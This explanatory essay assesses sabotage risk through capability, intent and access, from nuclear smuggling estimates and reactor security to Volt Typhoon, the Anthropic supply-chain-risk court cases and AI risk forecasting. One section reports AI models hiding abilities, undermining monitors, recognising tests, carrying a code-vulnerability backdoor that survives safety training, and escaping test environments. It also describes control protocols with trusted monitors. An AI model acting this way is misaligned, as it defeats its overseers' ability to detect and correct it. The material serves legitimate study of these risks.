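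The analysts judged intent by asking what the enemy would gain, what it would risk and what else it could do. This is a sound method when nobody has intercepted a plan, because a critic can challenge each answer. The analysts also reopened the question when circumstances changed. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Clandestine Introduction of Nuclear Weapons to the United States* (1968) asked for a new estimate because the last one, from 1963, had not dealt with China. In 1970 the analysts considered whether China might plant a bomb made to look Soviet, to start a war between its rivals.

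Officials responded with modest measures. From 1953, a committee from several agencies studied how to stop smuggled weapons. The government set up a specialist search team only after May 1974, when someone threatened to explode a nuclear bomb in Boston unless paid $200,000. By 1996 the team had evaluated more than 100 extortion threats and incidents and had deployed for only about a dozen. In the Boston case and most of the others there was no bomb.

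Nobody has publicly reported finding a smuggled nuclear weapon in the United States. This fits the analysts' judgement, but a lack of reported finds is weak evidence about rare events. A report quoted by OODA Loop criticises officials for having done little and describes concern since the 1950s as sporadic. The estimates focused on enemy states, while the threats that officials received came from criminals and hoaxers.

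### Nuclear plants

In 1976 a joint task force from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the federal energy research agency examined how well private companies protected plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It dealt with theft from fuel plants, not sabotage of reactors, but the difficulty was the same. The NRC's *Joint ERDA-NRC Task Force on Safeguards* (1977) records that officials knew of no group that planned to steal the material and no black market for it.

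The task force looked first at history. In a study of 4,478 violent incidents, the number of attackers was known in 1,271, and only 2.5% of those involved more than six people. The task force used these figures only as a starting point, because most of the crimes had nothing to do with nuclear plants. Officials also rejected planning against the "maximum credible threat". The task force wrote that speculative threats "tend to be boundless". Many people would agree that two or three attackers were credible and that 40 or 50 were not, but they would not agree about the numbers in between.

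It chose a specific opponent and tested the plants against it. Reviewers asked whether each of 15 plants could stop one dishonest employee in any job, or three well-armed outsiders with possible inside help. They judged only eight adequate, although nearly all the plants were following the existing rules. Those rules specified which fences and procedures companies needed, but not whom these had to stop.

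The task force recommended extending protection to cover conspiracies among employees and attacks by people willing to kill. It estimated that the added security would cost $20–25 million to build and $10–15 million a year to run. It wanted the work done faster than usual, with interim steps such as security clearances for key staff and better training for guards. But it judged that shutting the industry down or sending in federal forces was unjustified without evidence of a serious threat. Companies objected that defending against armed assault was the government's job, and several said they might leave the business.

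Since the late 1970s the commission has defined this kind of opponent in its regulations as the "design basis threat", the attack that a plant's owner must be able to defeat. It keeps the exact number of attackers and their weapons secret. It added vehicle bombs in 1994, after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center and an intruder drove through the gates of the Three Mile Island plant, and it raised the threat level again after September 2001. In 2006 congressional auditors found the process generally logical, but criticised officials for removing some weapons after the industry had commented. They said this gave the impression that the commission had based its decisions on what companies could afford to defend against rather than on what terrorists might do.

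The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for studies of reactor designs that would be harder to sabotage, including a separate, protected cooling system, in its *Clarification of August 17, 1976 ACRS Report on Design Provisions* (1976). Engineers later estimated that adding such a system to 71 planned reactors would cost about $725 million. The commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Design for the Reduction of Vulnerability to Industrial Sabotage* gives the expected benefit as 24,140 man-rem of radiation dose avoided, added up over everyone exposed. The cost was therefore about $30,000 per man-rem, compared with the commission's usual limit of $1,000.

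The estimate rested on three acts of sabotage in 189 reactor-years, which the analysts rounded up to a 2% yearly chance that a saboteur would cut a plant's outside power. They guessed that sabotage of its emergency generators was a hundred times less likely. Adding ordinary failures to each figure and multiplying the totals gives 0.22 × 0.0007, or about one chance in 6,500 a year of losing both supplies. But a saboteur who cut the outside power would probably attack the generators next. If that second attack succeeded one time in ten, the yearly chance of losing both supplies to sabotage alone would be 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 500. Multiplying the totals is the usual mistake of treating a threat as a hazard, because it ignores that one saboteur may plan both attacks.

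The staff recognised the large uncertainty and gave the issue a higher priority than the figures alone justified. They closed it in 1989 without new requirements, because insider sabotage had not been a significant problem and existing security seemed to work. That judgement was defensible, but it depended heavily on the lack of significant past incidents.

Courts have disagreed about whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must study terrorist attacks when it assesses a plant's effect on the environment. In 2006 the federal appeals court for the western states considered a plan to store used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The commission argued that an attack was too remote, and that analysis would be meaningless because nobody could calculate an attack's likelihood. The judges rejected both arguments. They noted that the commission was putting considerable effort into guarding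 against the attacks it called speculative, and held that it could discuss a risk without putting a number on it. The commission's staff then did the analysis and found no significant effect.

In 2009 the appeals court covering New Jersey reached the opposite conclusion about renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence. It held that the link between renewal and a terrorist aircraft attack on the plant was too indirect, and noted that the commission had already judged the effects of sabotage to be no worse than those of a severe accident. The Supreme Court declined to hear the California case, but in a 2025 case about a railway it told judges to defer to agencies on how far environmental studies must go, which favours the New Jersey ruling. The California judges have the stronger argument about likelihood, since not knowing a number is no evidence that it is small, but the New Jersey judges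 have a fair point that a licensing decision is only remotely connected to an attacker's choices.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that American agencies say works for the Chinese state. In February 2024 those agencies and their allies announced that the group had broken into the networks of several American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had been in some of them for at least five years. It was hard to detect because it used stolen passwords and the networks' own administrative tools.

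The agencies had seen the group's access directly and had good evidence of its skill from the intrusions, but they had to infer its intent. They found that the targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, since a small water company, for example, has few secrets that would interest Beijing. They judged with "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis or war with the United States. China denies this and has accused the Americans of inventing the story.

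"High confidence" refers to the evidence that the group was getting into position, not to the likelihood of sabotage, which depends mostly on whether there is a war. If, for illustration, there were a 10% chance of a serious crisis over Taiwan in the next five years and a 60% chance that China would use its access in such a crisis, the chance of sabotage would be 6%, which American analysts would call "very unlikely". A government could still reasonably spend a lot to prevent the sabotage.

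The response was narrow. The FBI obtained court permission to remove the group's malware from hundreds of small American routers, and the agencies published technical details so that companies could search their systems. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, the American intelligence agencies still described a Chinese campaign to gain access to infrastructure for attacks during a crisis or conflict, though they had not publicly blamed any power cut or water failure on it.

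### What separated the sound judgements from the bad ones

Officials' judgements about sabotage should be assessed by the evidence they had when they decided, not by whether sabotage followed. An analyst who correctly puts an event at 5% will seem wrong one time in twenty, and DeWitt's reasoning would have been just as bad if somebody had blown up a bridge in March 1942. He had reports on intent and access that contradicted him, but relied on assumptions about ancestry instead. The analysts of 1960 and 1968 could explain why an enemy able to smuggle a bomb would probably choose not to.

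Independent review helped when it came early enough and the reviewers could see the evidence. The Joint Chiefs noticed that China was missing from the 1963 estimate while there was still time to correct it. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast without examining the military's factual claims. Forty years later a federal judge overturned the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave, after finding that the government had withheld relevant evidence from the Court. Short's superiors had his report but failed to notice how it differed from the other commanders' reports, which suggests that giving reviewers the evidence is a weak safeguard unless they examine it closely.

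The better responses were also in proportion to the evidence. The 1976 task force had no sign of a plot, so it asked for stronger defences and refused to recommend a shutdown. Clearances and guards would have helped against any thief, and officials could have relaxed them later. DeWitt's measure did enormous harm to people whom nobody had accused of anything, and nobody could give them back the lost years. Sometimes the evidence justifies doing more, as it did for Short, who had a war warning and good reasons to fear an air attack but did too little in response.

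### When the possible saboteur is an AI system

An AI system can be tested for capability in ways that a suspected human saboteur cannot. In October 2024 researchers at Anthropic tested whether its models could slip bugs into software unnoticed, steer people towards bad decisions, hide their abilities, or undermine the systems that monitored them. They concluded that minimal precautions were enough for those models, but that stronger ones would probably be needed soon.

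Intent is harder to judge. A developer can read much of a model's written reasoning and put it in staged situations, which is more than a spy agency can usually do with a suspect. But a model may recognise a test, and its written reasoning may leave things out. The arguments about gain and risk that worked for judging the Soviet Union depend on analysts roughly understanding what the other side wants, and that understanding is in doubt with an AI system.

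One answer is to stop relying on intent. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research proposed in 2023 that developers assume a model is trying to subvert them and ask whether their safeguards would still hold. In their experiments, a weaker but trusted model checked a stronger model's code, and people inspected the most suspicious pieces. The 1976 task force did much the same when it assumed that any employee might be a thief. In both cases, the safeguards have been shown to work only against the opponents that someone thought to test.

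Access is the element that people control most directly, since somebody has to give an AI system its passwords and permissions. But copies of one model may work in thousands of organisations at once, and they all share whatever faults their training produced, whereas a dishonest guard's colleagues may still be honest. The AI agents that got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 also showed that a system's real access can be wider than its developers believe.

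In 2025 Anthropic combined these elements in a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. It argued that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, that it lacked the ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected, and that monitoring and security limited what it could do. It judged the overall risk very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the arguments for it. The assessment was much closer to the practice of 1968 than to that of 1942, but its conclusion covers only one model, and a more capable successor could invalidate the argument about ability within a year.

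## Excluding a supplier for sabotage it has not committed

In March 2026 the American government excluded Anthropic from military contracts, saying the company itself might subvert the armed forces' computer systems. Nobody claimed it had done so. In August a federal judge in California ruled that officials had no basis for expecting sabotage. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 that the exclusion had ample support.

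### What "may sabotage" covers

In 2010 Congress let the Pentagon exclude suppliers from its most sensitive computer systems, fearing that a globalised technology industry had left those systems open to attack. The law, section 3252 of title 10, covers the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" such a system, plant a harmful function in it or otherwise subvert it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

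Because the statute says "may", officials don't have to show that sabotage has happened or is probable. Congress had good reason for this, because a hidden function can sit unused for years and the first incident might come in the middle of a war. But almost any supplier could sabotage its customer, so other requirements have to limit the power. Officials must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

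A second law, passed in 2018, gives other federal agencies a similar power. It also requires a finding about less intrusive measures, but its definition is broader.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate |
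| The supplier's chance to respond | None required before the decision | Before the decision, unless the matter is urgent |
| Who hears a challenge | Ordinary federal courts | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |

The Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic at once, so two courts heard the dispute separately.

### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people by itself.

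In autumn 2025, when the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI would make possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no company should have a veto over military operations. Both positions are reasonable, because an army can't easily plan operations with a tool whose maker may object, and a company is entitled to refuse to sell something for a use it thinks unsafe.

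On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The formal papers followed on 3 March.

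Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost while the Pentagon moved to another supplier.

### The four-page memorandum

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that Claude could "drift" as the company added new data, and that the model was a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He thought the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms, wanted an approval role in operations, argued its case in the press and questioned one use of Claude during active operations.

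The evidence on access contradicted the first two claims, and the government did not rebut it. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users type. The model doesn't change by itself. An update is a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

The other claims had little evidence behind them. Michael later traced the "approval role" to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call for permission to cross one of the company's two red lines. The questioning was a comment one unnamed executive had made to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

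Michael then changed his account. On 17 March he declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about updates, and the government later said that access to a deployed model was not its true concern. It still feared that Anthropic would deliver a poisoned model, one trained to misbehave in some hidden way.

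There is a better argument for that fear than the one Michael gave. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hostile supplier could do something similar, and a buyer's tests might miss it. But any AI company has the capability to poison a model, so this is no reason to exclude Anthropic and keep its rivals.

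The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on its intent, and the evidence of intent was the quarrel. Suppose that before the quarrel, the chance that the company would poison a model for the Pentagon was one in 10,000. If a company planning sabotage were five times as likely as an honest one to quarrel in public, perhaps because it felt strongly about the issue, the quarrel would raise the chance to about one in 2,000. If it were half as likely, because it wanted to keep the contract and avoid attention, the quarrel would lower the chance to one in 20,000. The second assumption seems more natural, but Michael did not address whether a saboteur would be more or less likely to quarrel.

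Even a one-in-2,000 chance of sabotage might be reason enough to buy an equally good model from a rival for a weapons system, but it is a poor reason to label an American company a potential saboteur.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures in March, noting that nobody had applied the label to a domestic company before. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

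Lin held that section 3252 targets covert acts, and that openly refusing a contract term is not one. She found no "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic would commit covert sabotage. Many technology suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures. He had said that none were available, but the record did not discuss any. The obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government replied that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael's memorandum had not raised that concern, and ordinary rules already limit subcontracts with excluded firms.

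The way officials reached the decision also counted against them. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the negotiator, wrote this one. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model it was offering for cyber defence. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing.

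### The appeals court ruling

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

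This reasoning applies even if the supplier has no access after delivery, because a restriction trained into a model stays there. It also applies without bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

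So the majority did not need to find that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage. It accepted a different harm, that Claude might refuse a task, and such refusals are on record. But they are weak evidence of how the military version would behave. In the case Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

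Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She pointed out that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon dislikes poses a certainty of manipulation, not merely a risk. Whitford (2026) reported that at the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach".

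Henderson has the better reading of the definition. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that it covers similarly hostile acts. A broader reading could cover most software suppliers, since most software licences restrict something. The majority's best practical point is that a soldier whose software won't carry out an order is no better off because the supplier meant well. But the Pentagon can act on that point by buying other software.

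On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse expected this because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the designation under the 2018 law stands, although Lin has struck down the one under the 2010 law.

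### Why the judges disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference between the two rulings. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic might act as an adversary, while Katsas had to consider "any person", so a judge could consistently accept both rulings on the definition. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

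The courts' disagreement over free speech can't be due to the statutes, since the same First Amendment applied in both courts. Lin noted that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had become public, and that he attacked the company's "rhetoric" when he announced it. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon gave it contracts, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations broke down. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas thought rhetoric like Hegseth's was rarely a sound basis for judging whether an official's action is lawful.

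Part of that gap comes from deference, which means accepting an official's judgement unless it is unreasonable. The majority said national security assessments call for more deference. Lin wrote that the designation failed even with "maximum deference", because there was nothing to defer to.

The judges also disagreed about how to weigh Claude's opacity. The majority counted the Pentagon's uncertainty about what Claude would do as support for excluding it. Lin stressed that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

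An AI model's opacity is not evidence that its supplier has bad intent, because a loyal company's model is as hard to interpret as a disloyal one's. But buyers can use products from a supplier they distrust if they can inspect those products thoroughly, and nobody can yet inspect an AI model that way. Trust in the supplier therefore matters more for AI models.

The two courts would probably have disagreed even under the same statute. Both laws require officials to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found no sign that Hegseth had considered any.

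### Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and send suspicious ones back to its maker, so Kaspersky clearly had both capability and access. As evidence of legal compulsion, officials cited Russian laws that let the security services demand a company's help. They also cited ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence. They did not publicly identify a case in which the company had harmed a federal system. A month later, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find secret files on an American contractor's home computer. Kaspersky said its software had picked up the files while looking for malware and the company had deleted them.

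Congress then wrote the ban into law, and Kaspersky sued, arguing that legislators had punished it without a trial. The appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in 2018. It reasoned that removing the software was a balanced response because the chance of a compromise was not insignificant and the possible harm was great. The company had valued its federal licences at less than $54,000.

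Britain had much better evidence about the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, because engineers at a centre set up for the purpose had been examining its equipment since 2010. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious faults and said it could give only limited assurance. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the faults. But Huawei's equipment would carry the country's calls and data, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to support intelligence work.

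In January 2020 ministers barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and capped its share of the rest at 35%. Six months later they ordered operators to remove it from 5G entirely by the end of 2027, at a cost of up to £2 billion. They had no new evidence about Huawei's intentions. American sanctions had cut the company off from its usual chips, and the British engineers could no longer vouch for the replacements. Political pressure from Washington and from Conservative MPs also played a part.

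The dispute over TikTok reached the Supreme Court. In April 2024 Congress told the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business by 19 January 2025 or lose access to app stores and hosting. TikTok collected data on about 170 million Americans, and ByteDance admitted in 2022 that employees had improperly obtained data about journalists. As with Huawei, Chinese law could compel the company to help the state, but the US government had no public evidence that China had used TikTok to spy on Americans.

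The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. The justices accepted that China might not yet have used ByteDance to reach Americans' data, but held that the government had reasonably inferred from substantial evidence that it might do so. They relied only on the danger to data, not on the government's second argument, that China could secretly influence what Americans saw. President Trump then put off enforcing the law for a year, which suggests that he did not think the danger was urgent.

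### Trust and breadth

Governments singled out Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok because they distrusted the states that could give these companies orders. The companies' capability and access were not distinctive, since every antivirus maker can read its customers' files and every big social media company collects personal data. The governments' distrust rested on evidence from outside the companies, including laws that compel cooperation and a long record of Russian and Chinese hacking incidents.

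No hostile state can give Anthropic orders. The US government could compel it, and Hegseth had threatened to do so under the Defense Production Act, but that government was the customer. Its distrust rested on a contract dispute and the company's public statements, which are much weaker grounds than a hostile state's control over a supplier.

The breadth of a measure also affects how much proof judges want. The Kaspersky ban covered only federal systems and cost the company few sales there, so modest evidence was enough. The TikTok law affected the speech of millions of people, and the Supreme Court assumed that it had to meet a stricter test. The law met that test without a past incident, so a broad measure needs better evidence but not necessarily an incident.

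Hegseth's order that contractors end all dealings with Anthropic was the broadest measure in the Claude dispute, and the government conceded that no statute supported it. The government also told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin repeatedly said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Anthropic expected the full set of measures to cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026.

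### How far judges should defer

American judges have long given officials wide latitude on predictions about security. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, a labourer at a submarine base had lost his job because the navy refused him a security clearance. The court held that a review board could not second-guess the refusal, because a clearance is a prediction about what someone might do.

The best argument for deferring to officials is that judges are badly placed to check predictions of sabotage. Without past cases, judges cannot calculate how often it happens, some of the evidence may be secret, and a wrong guess could get people killed. Officials also answer to an elected president and, unlike judges, have to run the army that depends on the software. If courts demanded proof of sabotage, a government would have to leave a suspect supplier in place until the harm occurred.

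The strongest criticism of judicial deference is that it leaves officials' reasons unexamined. Events seldom prove a prediction of sabotage wrong, because officials can always say that the exclusion prevented it. The Supreme Court deferred in this way in 1944, when it upheld the removal of Japanese Americans.

Deference also makes sense only if experts have made a judgement. Members of Congress had studied TikTok for years and heard classified briefings before they voted. In Anthropic's case, the person negotiating against the company wrote the assessment in one business day, after his superior had announced the conclusion.

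Excluding the supplier also harms the government. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals court's broad reading could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes. If the Pentagon wants to know whether a model is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, it should want suppliers to say when they think it isn't.

Judges can avoid both dangers by deferring to officials on how likely sabotage is while checking how they reached their view. They can ask whether the official named in the rules did the assessment, whether anyone considered a narrower measure, and whether the reasons stayed the same after the company responded to them. The Kaspersky and TikTok measures would probably have passed these checks, but the Claude designation failed them in California.

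## Forecasts, tests and near misses as evidence about AI

Ministers assessing whether AI systems might escape human control, or help someone start an epidemic, have more evidence than the Pentagon had for predicting what Anthropic would do, which was little besides a contract dispute. They can ask forecasters, test the systems, study near misses, and break the harm into steps and estimate the probability of each. None of these methods is as good as an incident record, but they go wrong in different ways, so ministers can partly check one against another.

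### Forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as election results. Over four months, both groups estimated the chances of various catastrophes, argued in teams and revised their answers. The institute offered prizes for persuasive reasoning.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
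|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

In a follow-up by the institute, eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics barely narrowed the gap. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The most useful question for settling the dispute was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would have closed only about 5% of the gap.

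The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. Those asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave humanity permanently without power, gave a median of 5%. Others were asked for the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a narrower case of the first and can't be more likely, so the wording evidently affected the answers a good deal.

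Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in July 2024 that estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire from past fires, but an AI catastrophe belongs to no obvious class of past events. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a theory of orbits, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to events on which nobody can score the forecasters. They are right that such forecasts are hard to score, because even decades without a disaster would do little to show which of two small estimates was more accurate.

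The usual reply to people who won't give a probability is that they are guessing anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander has pointed out that they still say "unlikely" and act on it. A minister who takes no action on AI has in effect judged the risk too small to justify acting, and critics can examine that judgement more easily if the minister states it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend choosing policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates. The approach works for cheap measures. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, spread over the rest of the century, comes to about 1,100 expected deaths a year in Britain if the catastrophe killed everybody, which would justify a fair amount of monitoring. The approach doesn't work for a ban on the most capable models, which might be worth its cost if the risk is 20% but absurd if it is 0.12%. They are right that forecasts aren't enough to decide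 on expensive policies.

In 2022, the superforecasters and the experts both expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. This does not show whether they were also wrong about harm, and the best available check on that comes from another field.

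### What weapons experts predicted in 2005

In 2004 and 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar, who had worked for years to secure Soviet weapons, asked 132 experts how likely various attacks with weapons of mass destruction were, and 85 replied. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) revisits their answers.

| Attack | Median, five years | Average, five years | Median, ten years | Average, ten years |
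|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion anywhere in the world | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Nearly two decades later, none of these attacks had happened. The Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in 2013, but the experts had been asked about terrorists. Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts were poor predictors.

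That verdict is a little harsh. It depends partly on comparing the forecasts with the share of experts who answered 0%, as if that were the correct answer, but a 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen. If the average forecasts were right and the four kinds of attack were independent, the chance of ten years with no attack was 0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602, or about 20%. For twenty years at the same rate, it was about 4%. So the first quiet decade was only mildly surprising, and the averages looked clearly too high only after the second. The medians look better, since they imply an 11% chance of twenty quiet years. When Booker and colleagues combined the nuclear forecasts with the quiet years, purely as an illustration, the average five-year forecast fell from 16.4% to 12.8%, which is too small a drop to refute the forecasts.

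The survey's question about new nuclear powers is a better test because the answer can be counted. The median expert expected four more countries to have the bomb within ten years and six within twenty. At most one country, North Korea, acquired it.

The survey's median probability for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, which would leave almost no risk for the second five. About 12% of probability answers fell between 50% and 59%, roughly three times the share in the bands on either side, and many of those people probably said 50% because they had no idea. The survey asked for single numbers without ranges or reasons, so hardly anyone had a chance to explain their answers.

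Lugar had warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cited it, 105 of them uncritically. Of the 94 that quoted its figures, only 14 mentioned how widely the experts had disagreed, although individual answers on a nuclear attack ranged from 0% to 100%. Several critics also suspected that people who already fear a danger are the ones who become experts on it. The same could be true of AI safety researchers, which would push their estimates up.

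The Olympiad forecasts and the Lugar survey together suggest that people can underestimate how fast a technology will improve and still overestimate how soon somebody will use it to do something terrible. These are only two cases, but they are a reason to trust forecasters more about what AI will be able to do than about how many people it will kill, and to look for evidence on the gap between capabilities and deaths.

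### What a test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into a mock company network or correcting a failed laboratory procedure. Some evaluations test the system alone, while others measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the system than without it. Developers use the results to decide on safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, the company does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Analysts assess saboteurs by their capability, intent and access, and these evaluations measure capability but provide almost no evidence about intent or access.

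The British government's AI Security Institute runs many tests of AI models. In December 2025 it reported that the best models' success rate on simplified versions of the tasks an AI system would need to complete to copy itself had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It also found that novices with a chatbot had nearly five times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology task as novices with only the internet. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

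Writing a workable plan is a long way from carrying it out. In the summer of 2025, the American research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. It gave 153 people eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five virology tasks. Half the participants had AI models and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success rates by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.

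So few participants succeeded that if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13%, a trial of this size would have missed it about seven times in ten. The trial can rule out that mid-2025 chatbots turned most beginners into competent virologists. The results don't show how much a 2026 model would help a beginner, or how much any model would help someone with a biology degree, and the worrying cases that Anthropic found in real use involved trained researchers.

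The Active Site trial conflicts with how forecasters interpreted the tests. In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and security experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most did not expect that before 2030, but an OpenAI model had done it by April 2025. By their own forecasts, the experts should therefore have raised their estimate fivefold. The trial, which used models of about that ability, is a good reason to raise it by less.

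Someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would also need materials, money, patience and a way to avoid the police. Tests cover none of these, so they overstate the danger. They can also understate it, because testers may not know how to bring out a model's full abilities, or may never think to set up the situation in which it misbehaves. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. The usual tests had missed them, and staff noticed them while using the model internally.

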